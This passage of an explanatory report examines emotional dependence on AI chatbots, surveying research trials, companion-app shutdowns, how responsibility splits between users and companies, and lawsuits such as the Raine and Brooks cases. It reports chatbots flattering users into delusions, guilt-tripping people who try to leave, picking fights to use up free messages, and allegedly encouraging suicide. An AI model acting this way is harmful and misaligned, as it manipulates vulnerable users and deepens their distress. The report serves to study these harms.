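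But the true figure could be higher, because compulsion is hard to detect in a transcript. Among the 63 users whose files had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours, which is too short to show a dependence that deepens over months.

### Which behaviours went with harm

Observable harm appeared in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. The next table shows how often each of the five most common behaviours occurred together with a harm. The rate per 100 is calculated from the published counts.

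| Behaviour | Times labelled | Conversations | Pairings with harm | Pairings per 100 labels | Commonest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 27 | 6 | Negative emotions |
| Sharing private life | 608 | 35 | 26 | 4 | Negative emotions |
| Depending on the AI for comfort | 178 | 16 | 25 | 14 | Dependency |
| Trusting the AI's personal advice | 201 | 22 | 21 | 10 | Dependency |
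| Deferring to the AI on emotional judgements | 87 | 13 | 20 | 23 | Dependency |

Confiding in a chatbot rarely coincided with harm, but letting it decide whether one's feelings were justified did so at about five times the rate. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from reading the 12 cases that a behaviour matters more when it occurs with others, such as dependence, deference or distress, and when the user has little other support. That is plausible, but they didn't test the combinations statistically, and a few talkative people could account for much of the pattern.

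The table is also partly circular. It lists "dependency" as a harm and depending on the AI for comfort as a behaviour, which helps explain why the two often appear together. Dependency and attachment account for about a fifth of the harm labels, so a person who regards neither as harmful in itself would count fewer harms.

One man was heartbroken when he told his Replika companion that his wife had been unfaithful and it responded by asking his name. A warmer chatbot might have served him better. A woman became upset when her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she couldn't afford one, though most safety teams would approve of that advice. A third user found the chatbot so comforting that she realised how lonely she had been. Another user, P1, sometimes told her AI partner that it had kept her alive and at other times that it no longer seemed to care whether she came back,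 so it would be hard to give their relationship a single score.

### Detecting it automatically

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three openly available language models could find the 14 behaviours. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of real instances it catches. For 12 of the behaviours, at least one setup reached their threshold of 0.70. No setup reached it for compulsive return or for having no need to talk to others, which are among the clearest signs of overreliance. The data contained only six examples across both behaviours, and no detector caught any.

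The researchers warn that the successful detectors would do worse in ordinary use, where real instances are much rarer than the one in five among the test messages. The best detector for emotional deference scored 0.93. If that means it caught 93% of instances and was right in 93% of its flags, then it wrongly flagged about 1.75% of the other messages. Only 87 of the 12,726 user turns in the full set showed deference. At the same rates, the detector would find about 81 of them and raise about 220 false alarms, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong. The actual share of wrong flags may be lower, since half of the other test messages were deliberately difficult. Still, a flag is a reason to read the conversation, but isn't enough to conclude anything about the user.

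### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Transcripts can't show whether a chatbot made anyone dependent. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied the question using both OpenAI's usage data and a randomised trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab.

Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to detect emotional content in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in over half of their conversations. Over three months, the rate stayed level or fell for most users and rose for a small group. The researchers say they couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the rise.

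The trial addressed that problem by assigning chatbots at random. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the study. Each participant had one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of task (personal conversation, non-personal conversation or whatever they liked). That made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

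In the first analysis, which Phang and colleagues summarise, voice seemed better for users. For the same amount of use, people with either voice version were less lonely and less dependent than people using text. But adjusting for the amount of use is risky here, because the assigned version may affect how long people talk. Comparing people who talked for equally long can therefore undo the balance that random assignment created. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the trial, and its October 2025 revision reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

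Worse outcomes were associated with users' own traits and with how much they chose to use the chatbot. Phang and colleagues report that how people felt at the start predicted how they felt at the end, and that the heaviest tenth of users became more dependent and socialised less. Neither traits nor chosen use were randomly assigned, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked for longer.

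The model may still matter. All three versions were ChatGPT, differing in voice and in a few instructions, and most participants did little more than the daily minimum, far less than Brooks did. Although participants on average ended the month less lonely but socialising less, the study had no group without a chatbot, so these changes can't be attributed to ChatGPT. Design may have some effect on how much people talk to the chatbot, since the engaging voice with no set task was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

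### What later trials add

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot much more. They made a Llama model more or less "relationship-seeking" with a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity whose strength can be varied. At the most relationship-seeking setting, the chatbot joked, confided and claimed to have feelings and experiences. At the least, it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

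This time the chatbot made a difference. On scales from 0 to 100, people with the warmer versions felt about 10 points more understood than people with the colder ones, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month, while sadness at parting grew. The researchers call this a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern also seen in addiction. They found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The effects are modest, but they occurred in a broad sample of adults, so they don't depend on recruiting lonely people.

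Kirk and colleagues also assigned the topic of conversation at random. Talking about emotional matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, while a warmer chatbot raised it by 2.7. The warmer chatbot had more effect on feeling understood, raising it by 10.3 points compared with 3.5 for the emotional topic. Outside a trial, the user largely chooses the topic and the company largely chooses the warmth, so whether the user or the company contributes more depends on which part of dependence one measures.

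*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Returning every day therefore seems to be weak evidence of emotional dependence. Grief at losing the companion may be a better sign, because few people would grieve for a word game.

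*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Following users for this long is an advantage over month-long trials. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and participants had chosen for themselves to use a companion. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but the same pattern could appear if people whose friendships were already failing were more likely to keep using companions.

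### Loneliness, design or fit

Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot may have been so lonely beforehand that they would have become attached to something else. The trial by OpenAI and MIT gives this explanation some support, since people's initial state predicted their outcomes and the version they were assigned had no detectable effect. But the steering trial suggests it isn't the whole explanation, because the same kinds of people became more attached to one version than to another.

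A second explanation is that the company designed the product to hold attention. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as making them feel guilty or mentioning what they would miss, which significantly increased engagement. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes seven deceptive patterns found in interviews, chat logs and the researchers' own test conversations. Some users said that chatbots picked fights with them until they ran out of free messages and had to pay.

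This is good evidence that such behaviour exists and can benefit companies, but weaker evidence that anyone planned it. Hiniker and colleagues infer many of the commercial motives from what a company could gain, and accept that future patterns might emerge unintentionally from training a model to keep people engaged. Intent matters less for attribution than it seems, because if a company rewards engagement and the chatbot becomes clingy as a result, that still follows from the company's product decisions.

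The remaining explanation is that the dependence came from the combination of this user and this chatbot. Hiniker and colleagues describe a woman who used Claude for routine tasks. When she asked it for an essay, it added an acknowledgement thanking its "human romantic partner". She took this as a confession and raised it with Claude, and they began a romantic relationship. Most essays don't include such a line, and most people would have laughed at it or deleted it.

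One striking case doesn't establish that fit is common. Loneliness and design could each add to dependence without interacting. Phang and colleagues report one possible interaction, in which people who were already dependent improved more with the engaging voice than with text. This result comes from the first analysis, so it deserves little weight, but it is a reason not to assume that a warm chatbot is always worse for vulnerable people. On present evidence, design and prior loneliness both contribute to dependence, and fit is a more reasonable explanation for particular cases than for the average user.

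### When the companion disappears

Emotional dependence might come from the user's loneliness, the chatbot's design, or the fit between the two, and each explanation predicts a different reaction when a service closes or changes. If loneliness alone explains the dependence, any attentive chatbot should do, and a user who loses one should switch to another without much grief. If the design is responsible, attachment should weaken when the chatbot's behaviour changes. If the fit is responsible, the user should mourn one particular companion and try to get it back.

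The companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023. In *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks analysed what 58 of its users wrote in the days before and after. Most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death, and most coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another platform. Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few were merely disappointed and others deeply distraught.

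This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any chatbot would have satisfied these users. They replaced the app and the model behind it, but tried hard to keep the character and the history they had developed with it. In effect, they ran a substitution test on themselves. But the result doesn't rule out the product explanation, since a gambler whose casino closes may also look for one just like it. It would help to know how many users were content with the copy a year later. People who answer questions about losing a companion are also likely to be the ones who minded the loss most.

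Replika provides a cleaner comparison, because the users and the app stayed the same while the chatbot's behaviour changed. When the company removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026). They were evidently attached, at least partly, to behaviour that the company could remove. This supports attributing the dependence to the product rather than to loneliness alone, but it is also compatible with attributing it to the fit between user and chatbot.

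The steering trial shows that distress alone is weak evidence of emotional dependence. Sadness at parting rose in every group as the month ended and participants faced losing daily access, even among people with cold and formal chatbots. Some distress seems to come with the end of any regular conversation. The warm versions increased it, and only that increase can be attributed to design.

Distress at a loss isn't proof of overreliance. People grieve for friends and pets without anyone concluding that the attachment was unhealthy, and here a company's decision was the immediate cause of the grief. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, an OpenAI forum summary of *“Death” of a Chatbot*, reports that users generally felt more closure when they chose the ending than when a platform imposed it. However, people who choose to leave may have been less attached.

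Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 ban services that "induce emotional dependence", wording that treats the product as the cause. Sixth Tone reports that two large chatbot services, Doubao and Qwen, ended their companion features that day. One user, Li, lost a character she had regarded as a complete person. A clinician who met her that week would have seen real distress, but would have needed to know about her life before July to judge whether she had been overreliant.

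### Aligning a chatbot with someone it changes

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want or what is good for them, must take account of the relationship between the person and the system. The usual approach specifies a person's goals and then checks whether the system meets them. This assumes that the goals are stable and exist independently of the system.

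Kirk and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds in a long relationship. The user's preferences develop partly through talking to the AI, which also adapts to the user. An AI can then score well by changing what the person wants. Someone who began by wanting company until he made friends may, after six months, want only the chatbot, and will truthfully report that he is satisfied. Kirk and colleagues therefore propose "socioaffective alignment", which concerns how an AI behaves within the social and psychological system that it creates with its user. They want it to address dilemmas such as the choice between present comfort and long-term well-being, or between AI companionship and human ties.

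They identify three features of close relationships: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side is replaceable, and past exchanges shape later ones. They argue that the user only has to perceive these features, so the AI needn't feel anything. They expect more users to perceive them, as the Soulmate users already did, as chatbots gain memory and adapt to individuals.

The later steering trial supports part of the argument. People's ratings after a first conversation overstated how engaging they would find a warm chatbot a month later. Developers use similar quick ratings in training, and a developer who relied on them would choose a warmer chatbot than users would eventually prefer.

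It is hard to decide which of a user's preferences should count. Relying on those he had before he met the chatbot would imply that no relationship can legitimately change a person, though human friendships often do. But if only his present preferences count, a user who is dependent and satisfied has no problem. Kirk and colleagues appeal to basic psychological needs as a standard independent of both. This is sensible, but somebody still has to judge whether a particular person's needs are unmet, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that such judgements can carry assumptions about how people ought to seek support. That risk is greatest for people with few alternatives to a chatbot.

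In an individual case, the most useful evidence is a comparison of the user's life before and during the relationship: his sleep, money, work, the people he sees, and whether he has tried to cut down and failed. If these are steady, a long and affectionate chat log is weak grounds for alarm. If they have worsened, the log can help show how, but it leaves out the role of the company behind the chatbot. Earp and colleagues call such relationships "layered" because of that company's influence.

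## Who is responsible when both parties contributed

People usually sue the company behind a chatbot, even though it isn't part of the human-AI pair. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide that April after months of conversation with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him. Insurance Journal (2025) reports OpenAI's response that Adam had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about what contributed to the death, but a court would still have to decide who is responsible for it.

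### Why a shared cause doesn't divide the blame

In the invented tripling example, a high-risk user of model B has a 9% chance of a delusional spiral, and 4 of those 9 percentage points come only from the combination of user and model.

The causal facts don't determine how to split those 4 points between the model and the user. Switching to the safer model would prevent two-thirds of these spirals, and so would switching to low-risk users. If we blamed each side for the share of harm that changing it would prevent, the shares would add up to 133%.

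Pair attribution describes a pattern of failure but leaves open who is accountable for it. The two parties' shares of responsibility needn't be equal, and one can be zero. A pedestrian run over on a crossing, for example, is a necessary cause of the accident but may bear no responsibility for it. The chatbot can't bear a share itself, because it has no money to pay damages and nobody can usefully punish it. Responsibility for its part has to pass to the people who built it and run it.

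### What does bear on responsibility

People usually judge responsibility by what someone knew, what they could have changed, what they gained and whether they were fit to choose at the time. In chatbot cases, the user, the developer that trained the model and the deployer that offers it to the public may each bear some responsibility. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, but many apps run on a model that another company trained.

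OpenAI had withdrawn its fawning update about a week before Allan Brooks asked his question about pi. This is strong evidence that the company knew of the fault, and weaker evidence that it knew flattery could make someone lose touch with reality. The Raines allege more specifically that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If nobody read those flags, OpenAI didn't quite know that Adam was at risk, but it would still have a hard time arguing that it had no warning, because it built the system to provide one.

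A deployer that didn't develop the model knows its own customers, including whether many of them are children, but relies on the developer for facts about the model. Those facts can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o on OpenAI's website didn't match the API version that other companies build on, although the two were supposed to match. The user generally knows least. Brooks suspected that he was deluded, but he asked the chatbot that was misleading him.

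The user has some power because he can close the app, but he can't retrain the model, and in the logs of 19 delusional episodes the strongest influence on the chatbot was its own earlier replies. The developer can change that tendency for everyone. A deployer can change the instructions and the memory, and can shut an account. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered the account to stay blocked. The parties disputed when OpenAI had reason to block the account, but not its ability to do so.

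Benefit is the weakest of the four grounds, because every seller benefits from its sales and users benefit from chatbots too, often a great deal. It matters when deciding who should bear a loss that nobody clearly deserved. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers, while an injury may overwhelm the person who suffers it. That reasoning applies well to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Benefit matters more for blame if a company kept a harmful feature because it was profitable, as several American states now allege happened with sycophancy.

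A person's capacity has to be judged at the time of each act. Brooks had the capacity of an ordinary adult when he first remarked on pi, but it would be unfair to judge what he did in the third week, after hundreds of hours of conversation and a lot of cannabis, as if he still did. The law is less forgiving of incapacity that people bring on themselves, and generally doesn't accept drunkenness as an excuse. That is a fair point against Brooks but a weaker one against Eugene Torres, because ChatGPT had praised ketamine to him before he increased his dose.

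Together, these grounds usually make the company more responsible than the user, and the gap widens as a spiral goes on. The exceptions are cases where the company had no reason to expect the harm and the user did, such as when a healthy adult sets out to get dangerous answers and works around each refusal.

### Psychiatry's warning about abuse

Family therapists had already faced a version of this problem in cases of domestic violence. Many used circular explanations, in which each step in a conflict is both a cause and an effect. For example, a wife criticises, her husband withdraws, she criticises more, and he hits her. The psychologist Michele Bograd attacked this approach in *Family Systems Approaches to Wife Battering* (1984). She argued that using phrases like "the battering couple" blamed the woman in part for her own beating, and that treating the partners as equal causes ignored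 that one was stronger and usually had more money.

Bograd feared that relational diagnoses would spread blame evenly within a family when it belonged to one member, whereas Heru feared that they would blame whole families.

Supporters of the relational approach answered in two ways. In *Love and Violence* (1990), Virginia Goldner and three fellow therapists held that a man is fully responsible for his violence, but that a therapist can still study what binds the couple together. The psychiatrists who proposed relational disorders in the 2002 research agenda for DSM-5 acknowledged that it was controversial to describe men's violence towards their wives as relational. They advised clinicians to check for violence in troubled marriages as regularly as they check for suicide risk in depression.

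Goldner's answer is right in principle, because explaining how a quarrel grew doesn't excuse the violence. But it only works if readers keep the explanation separate from the excuse, and judges and lawyers may not. DSM-5 has a more dependable safeguard, which is to list partner violence separately from relationship distress and give different codes to the person harmed and the person who did the harm. Leaving relationships out can also cause problems. The clinicians in Heyman and colleagues' 2018 study often missed a partner's violence when the patient was also depressed, which suggests that focusing on one person's illness can lead clinicians to overlook what someone else is doing to her.

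Accounts of chatbot failures, like accounts of a husband's violence, should say who did what, even though users aren't afraid of a chatbot and no one has established that it has intentions. "Brooks and ChatGPT spiralled into a shared delusion" describes the pattern but leaves out what each party did. An investigator should also write that Brooks speculated about numbers changing over time, that ChatGPT told him to warn security agencies, and, if Milton is right, that OpenAI had released the model after a week of testing.

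### Blaming the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for the failures of automated systems tends to fall on people. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a machine absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the machine's reputation. One case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the commentary blamed the pilots, but Elish argued that the automation had helped create the situation in which they failed.

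A chatbot user is a customer, and often the person hurt, rather than an operator whose job is to supervise the machine. But he is the nearest human, and companies have an obvious reason to blame him. In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI attributed the harm, to the extent that it had any cause, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists the rules. He needed a parent's permission to use the service, and he wasn't allowed to use it for self-harm or bypass its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

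OpenAI mainly argued that ChatGPT did not cause the death. As a fallback, it said that Adam's misuse had caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part", a phrase quoted in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. This wording is less revealing than OpenAI's decision not to make shared responsibility its main argument. Defence lawyers list every argument that might succeed, because they can lose the ones they leave out.

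That order makes sense because a company that says "it was the interaction" concedes that its product was a necessary part of the harm. Blaming the user alone is a better defence when the evidence allows it. Blaming the pair becomes useful once the evidence against the product is too strong to deny, because it can leave the company bearing only part of the loss. The risk Elish describes is therefore real, but it arises more in dividing damages than in explaining what happened.

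### Users are not passive

The user also plays an active part. Brooks got himself out of his delusion by checking ChatGPT's answers against Gemini's. An account in which ChatGPT simply acted on him can't explain this.

Research on domestic violence went through the same correction. In the late 1970s the psychologist Lenore Walker argued that women stay with violent men because of "learned helplessness", in which repeated failure to stop the violence teaches them to stop trying. For *Battered Women as Survivors* (1988), Edward Gondolf and Ellen Fisher studied the records of some 6,000 women in Texas shelters. They found that the women had typically tried many sources of help, which had often failed them, and that they tried more as the violence got worse. The finding may not hold for women who never reached a shelter, but it shows that a person can be a victim and still act.

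Denying users' agency also does practical harm. It can justify taking an AI companion away from people who are managing well with one, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that attachment or affection towards an AI can be meaningful without harming a person's autonomy. Denying agency is especially insulting to people with a psychiatric history, because others can then dismiss any choice they make as a symptom.

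This is difficult in court because any evidence that the user had agency can reduce the damages they recover. If Brooks was able to check with Gemini on 24 May, OpenAI's lawyers can ask why he didn't do so properly on 10 May. But being able to check properly doesn't put him at fault for not doing so, since few reasonable people would have known that the wording of the question mattered so much.

### How the law divides a loss

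Courts have long divided losses between careless people, relying mostly on three established rules. This section follows California law because most of the private suits are there.

Comparative fault reduces a claimant's damages by his own share of the fault. California adopted it in 1975 in *Li v. Yellow Cab* and extended it to defective products in 1978. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. A 1977 American model statute requires jurors to consider both the nature of each party's conduct and how far it caused the harm, but gives no formula for combining the two.

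The law requires a manufacturer to allow for foreseeable misuse of its product. Misuse is a complete defence only when it is so unusual that the maker couldn't have been expected to foresee it. This is a serious problem for the argument from OpenAI's terms of use, because a company that forbids people to use a chatbot for self-harm has shown that it foresaw they might. The terms could still support an argument that Adam was partly at fault, though the law judges a child only against a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience.

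Under the third rule, a defendant takes his victim as he finds him. Someone who carelessly knocks over a man with an unusually thin skull must pay for the whole injury, even if most people would only have been bruised. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are therefore no defence if they only made him easier to harm, but if he would have died anyway, ChatGPT didn't cause his death. To decide between these, the court has to answer the same question as in the substitution test, and it can't do so from the log alone.

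The thin-skull rule determines how much a careless defendant pays, but a court must first find that he was careless. For purely emotional harm, many courts also ask whether an ordinary person would have been seriously distressed. Even if a chatbot endangers only a tiny minority of users, as a company could argue, that minority is easy to foresee, because OpenAI itself estimates it at about half a million people a week. The estimate dates from October 2025, after the events in the Brooks and Raine cases, so it is better evidence of what the company knew later than of what it knew at the time.

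Under an older rule that is less favourable to families, courts have often treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which breaks the chain of causation. In 1960, a California appeals court allowed an exception where the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition that produced an impulse the person couldn't control. In such a case, the user's capacity therefore affects both their share of the fault and whether there is a claim at all.

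### Dividing damages in an invented case

Suppose a man with a mild psychiatric history loses his job and savings during a delusional spiral on a companion app. The app's owner runs it on another company's model. His losses come to $1.2 million, but $200,000 of that is treatment he would have needed anyway, so nobody owes him for it. Of the remaining $1 million, $400,000 is for economic loss, such as lost earnings, and $600,000 is for distress.

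The jury finds all three parties negligent. It assigns 50% of the fault to the developer for releasing a model it knew was sycophantic, and 30% to the deployer for adding a memory system and ignoring complaints. It assigns the remaining 20% to the user for continuing after a clear warning from his doctor while he was still well, and does not increase his share because of his history.

| Kind of loss | Amount | User bears | User can recover | From whom |
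|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | $400,000 | $80,000 | $320,000 | All of it from either company |
| Distress | $600,000 | $120,000 | $480,000 | $300,000 from the developer, $180,000 from the deployer |

He recovers $800,000 in all. California makes each negligent defendant liable for the whole of the economic loss but only for its own share of the distress. If the app's owner has gone bankrupt, he can collect $320,000 for economic loss and $300,000 for distress from the developer, but he loses the owner's $180,000 share of the distress damages. If he had instead proved that a defective product passed from one company to the other, California courts would generally let him collect the full $800,000 from either.

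The result depends heavily on percentages that nobody can calculate. If the jury had put 55% of the fault on the user, he would have recovered $450,000 in California. He would have recovered nothing in Florida, which since 2023 has barred most claimants who are more than half at fault from recovering damages. So a defense lawyer in Florida can win the whole case by persuading the jury that the user contributed more than the AI to the pair's failure.

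### The lawsuits up to December 2026

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, and Google, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot character, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrawn from the rest of his life before dying by suicide in 2024. The companies argued, among other things, that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The judge declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Earp and colleagues note that whether the law treats an AI system as a product or a service affects who is liable for it.

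*Garcia* never reached a verdict because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it, along with several similar suits. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. *Garcia* is therefore a useful precedent for getting a claim past the first stage of a lawsuit, but it doesn't establish how to divide fault between a boy and a chatbot.

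The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design and failure to warn. Part of the dispute is about how to read the chat log. The family counts 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages, and OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to help. These figures are compatible, and some messages may be in both counts, since a referral to a suicide line usually mentions suicide. Neither count shows what ChatGPT wrote at the most critical moments. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively, and said the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. By December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

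In February 2026 a California court brought the Raine case and others together as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, a group of twelve according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Brooks's suit is one of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases discussed in the motion for coordination concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Coordination puts trial preparation before one court without deciding that responsibility is the same in every case. It probably isn't, because a chatbot that discusses suicide with a boy in obvious distress has failed in a different way from one that tells a healthy recruiter he is a genius.

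More suits have followed. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes one by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT deepened delusions he already had. This claim of aggravation will directly test the thin-skull rule. In October 2026, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued over his death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and that the conversations led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. It would help to know whether Mathias or ChatGPT introduced that idea. On 1 December 2026, KQED reported that the San Francisco families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

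Sometimes the person harmed was outside the human-AI pair. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and hers is suing in California. *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, published by The Answer San Diego, reports that OpenAI failed to stop the federal case. Adams took no part in the conversations, so they give a court no fault of hers to weigh against OpenAI's. Soelberg's estate, however, has to contend with the fact that he killed her. A court could therefore award her family full compensation and his much less, even though both claims concern the same conversations.

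A woman widowed by the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is also suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 she was still contesting the company's free-speech defence, so the question the judge in *Garcia* left open is before a Florida federal court again.

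State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states followed on 14 October, and Texas sued later that month. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also allege that it used sycophancy and imitated emotion to manipulate users and build dependency. The main charge largely avoids the question of how to divide responsibility between the user and the model. To prove that a company misled the public, a state has to compare what the company said with what it knew, and any one user's behaviour hardly matters. But this charge does less for the people who were harmed, because a penalty paid to a state doesn't settle what happened to them.

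### Duties set by statute

A few statutes now assign duties before any harm occurs. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Its definition is broad enough that it may include a general assistant capable of sustaining a relationship. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's narrower law, in force since November 2025, requires similar reminders and a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general enforces it.

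Both laws impose duties only on the operator. But they would have done little for Brooks, because he knew he was talking to a chatbot, he wasn't suicidal when he came to believe the theory, and neither law requires an operator to do anything about a delusion. China's rules of July 2026 go further by banning services that induce emotional dependence, though someone must still decide when a user is dependent and what induced it.

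Another California law that took effect in January 2026, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore can't assign a share of the fault to its chatbot. Defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people, so OpenAI may tell a California jury that a user was partly to blame.

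## Choosing where to intervene

Family therapists often treat a quarrel as a loop, a pattern they call circular causality. A mother nags her teenage son because he won't get up, and he stays in bed partly because she nags. They reason that you can break the loop at any link, so the best place to intervene need not be where the fault lies. A therapist might ask the mother to stop nagging simply because she is the one who came for help.

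Paul Watzlawick, a family therapist in Palo Alto, thought people create much of their own suffering by trying to fix it. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT more than fifty times whether he was deluded. Each question was a sensible check, but ChatGPT reassured him each time, so the checking probably helped keep the delusion going.

The principle is only partly true of chatbots. In the logs of 19 delusional episodes, the strongest influence on the chatbot was its own earlier replies, so it might keep endorsing a delusion for some time after the user had stopped. Breaking the link between user and chatbot would weaken the pattern but might not end it. The principle can also be unfair. Users are often easier to reach than a company. Teaching them to distrust flattery may prevent the same spiral as training the model not to flatter, but they would then be compensating for the company's mistake.

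### Changing the model

A developer can train a model to agree less readily with false beliefs, which weakens the loop for every user at once. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI define and rate good replies to distressed users. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, each about twice its estimate for psychosis or mania.

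The table shows how far replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines became rarer after it updated GPT-5.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in poor replies in recent use | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Good replies in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

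The clinicians' figures are the most useful because they don't depend on OpenAI's automated scoring, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. They are also the least favourable, since a 39% fall leaves about six in ten of the poor replies, though these were deliberately difficult conversations. The columns aren't strictly comparable because the automated tests used an earlier GPT-5 as the baseline rather than GPT-4o. Clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies, so some of the remaining failures may be replies that another clinician would accept. None of the figures measure what happened to the people who read ChatGPT's replies.

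In November 2025 OpenAI added tests for delusions, mania and emotional reliance to the safety checks it runs before releasing a model. These tests should make it harder to release another model as fawning as the one it withdrew that April. But newer models aren't safer on every measure. Moore and colleagues found that relationship-building behaviour, such as expressing romantic affection, appeared in 13.6% of replies from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.0% of those from the larger and newer Opus 4.7.

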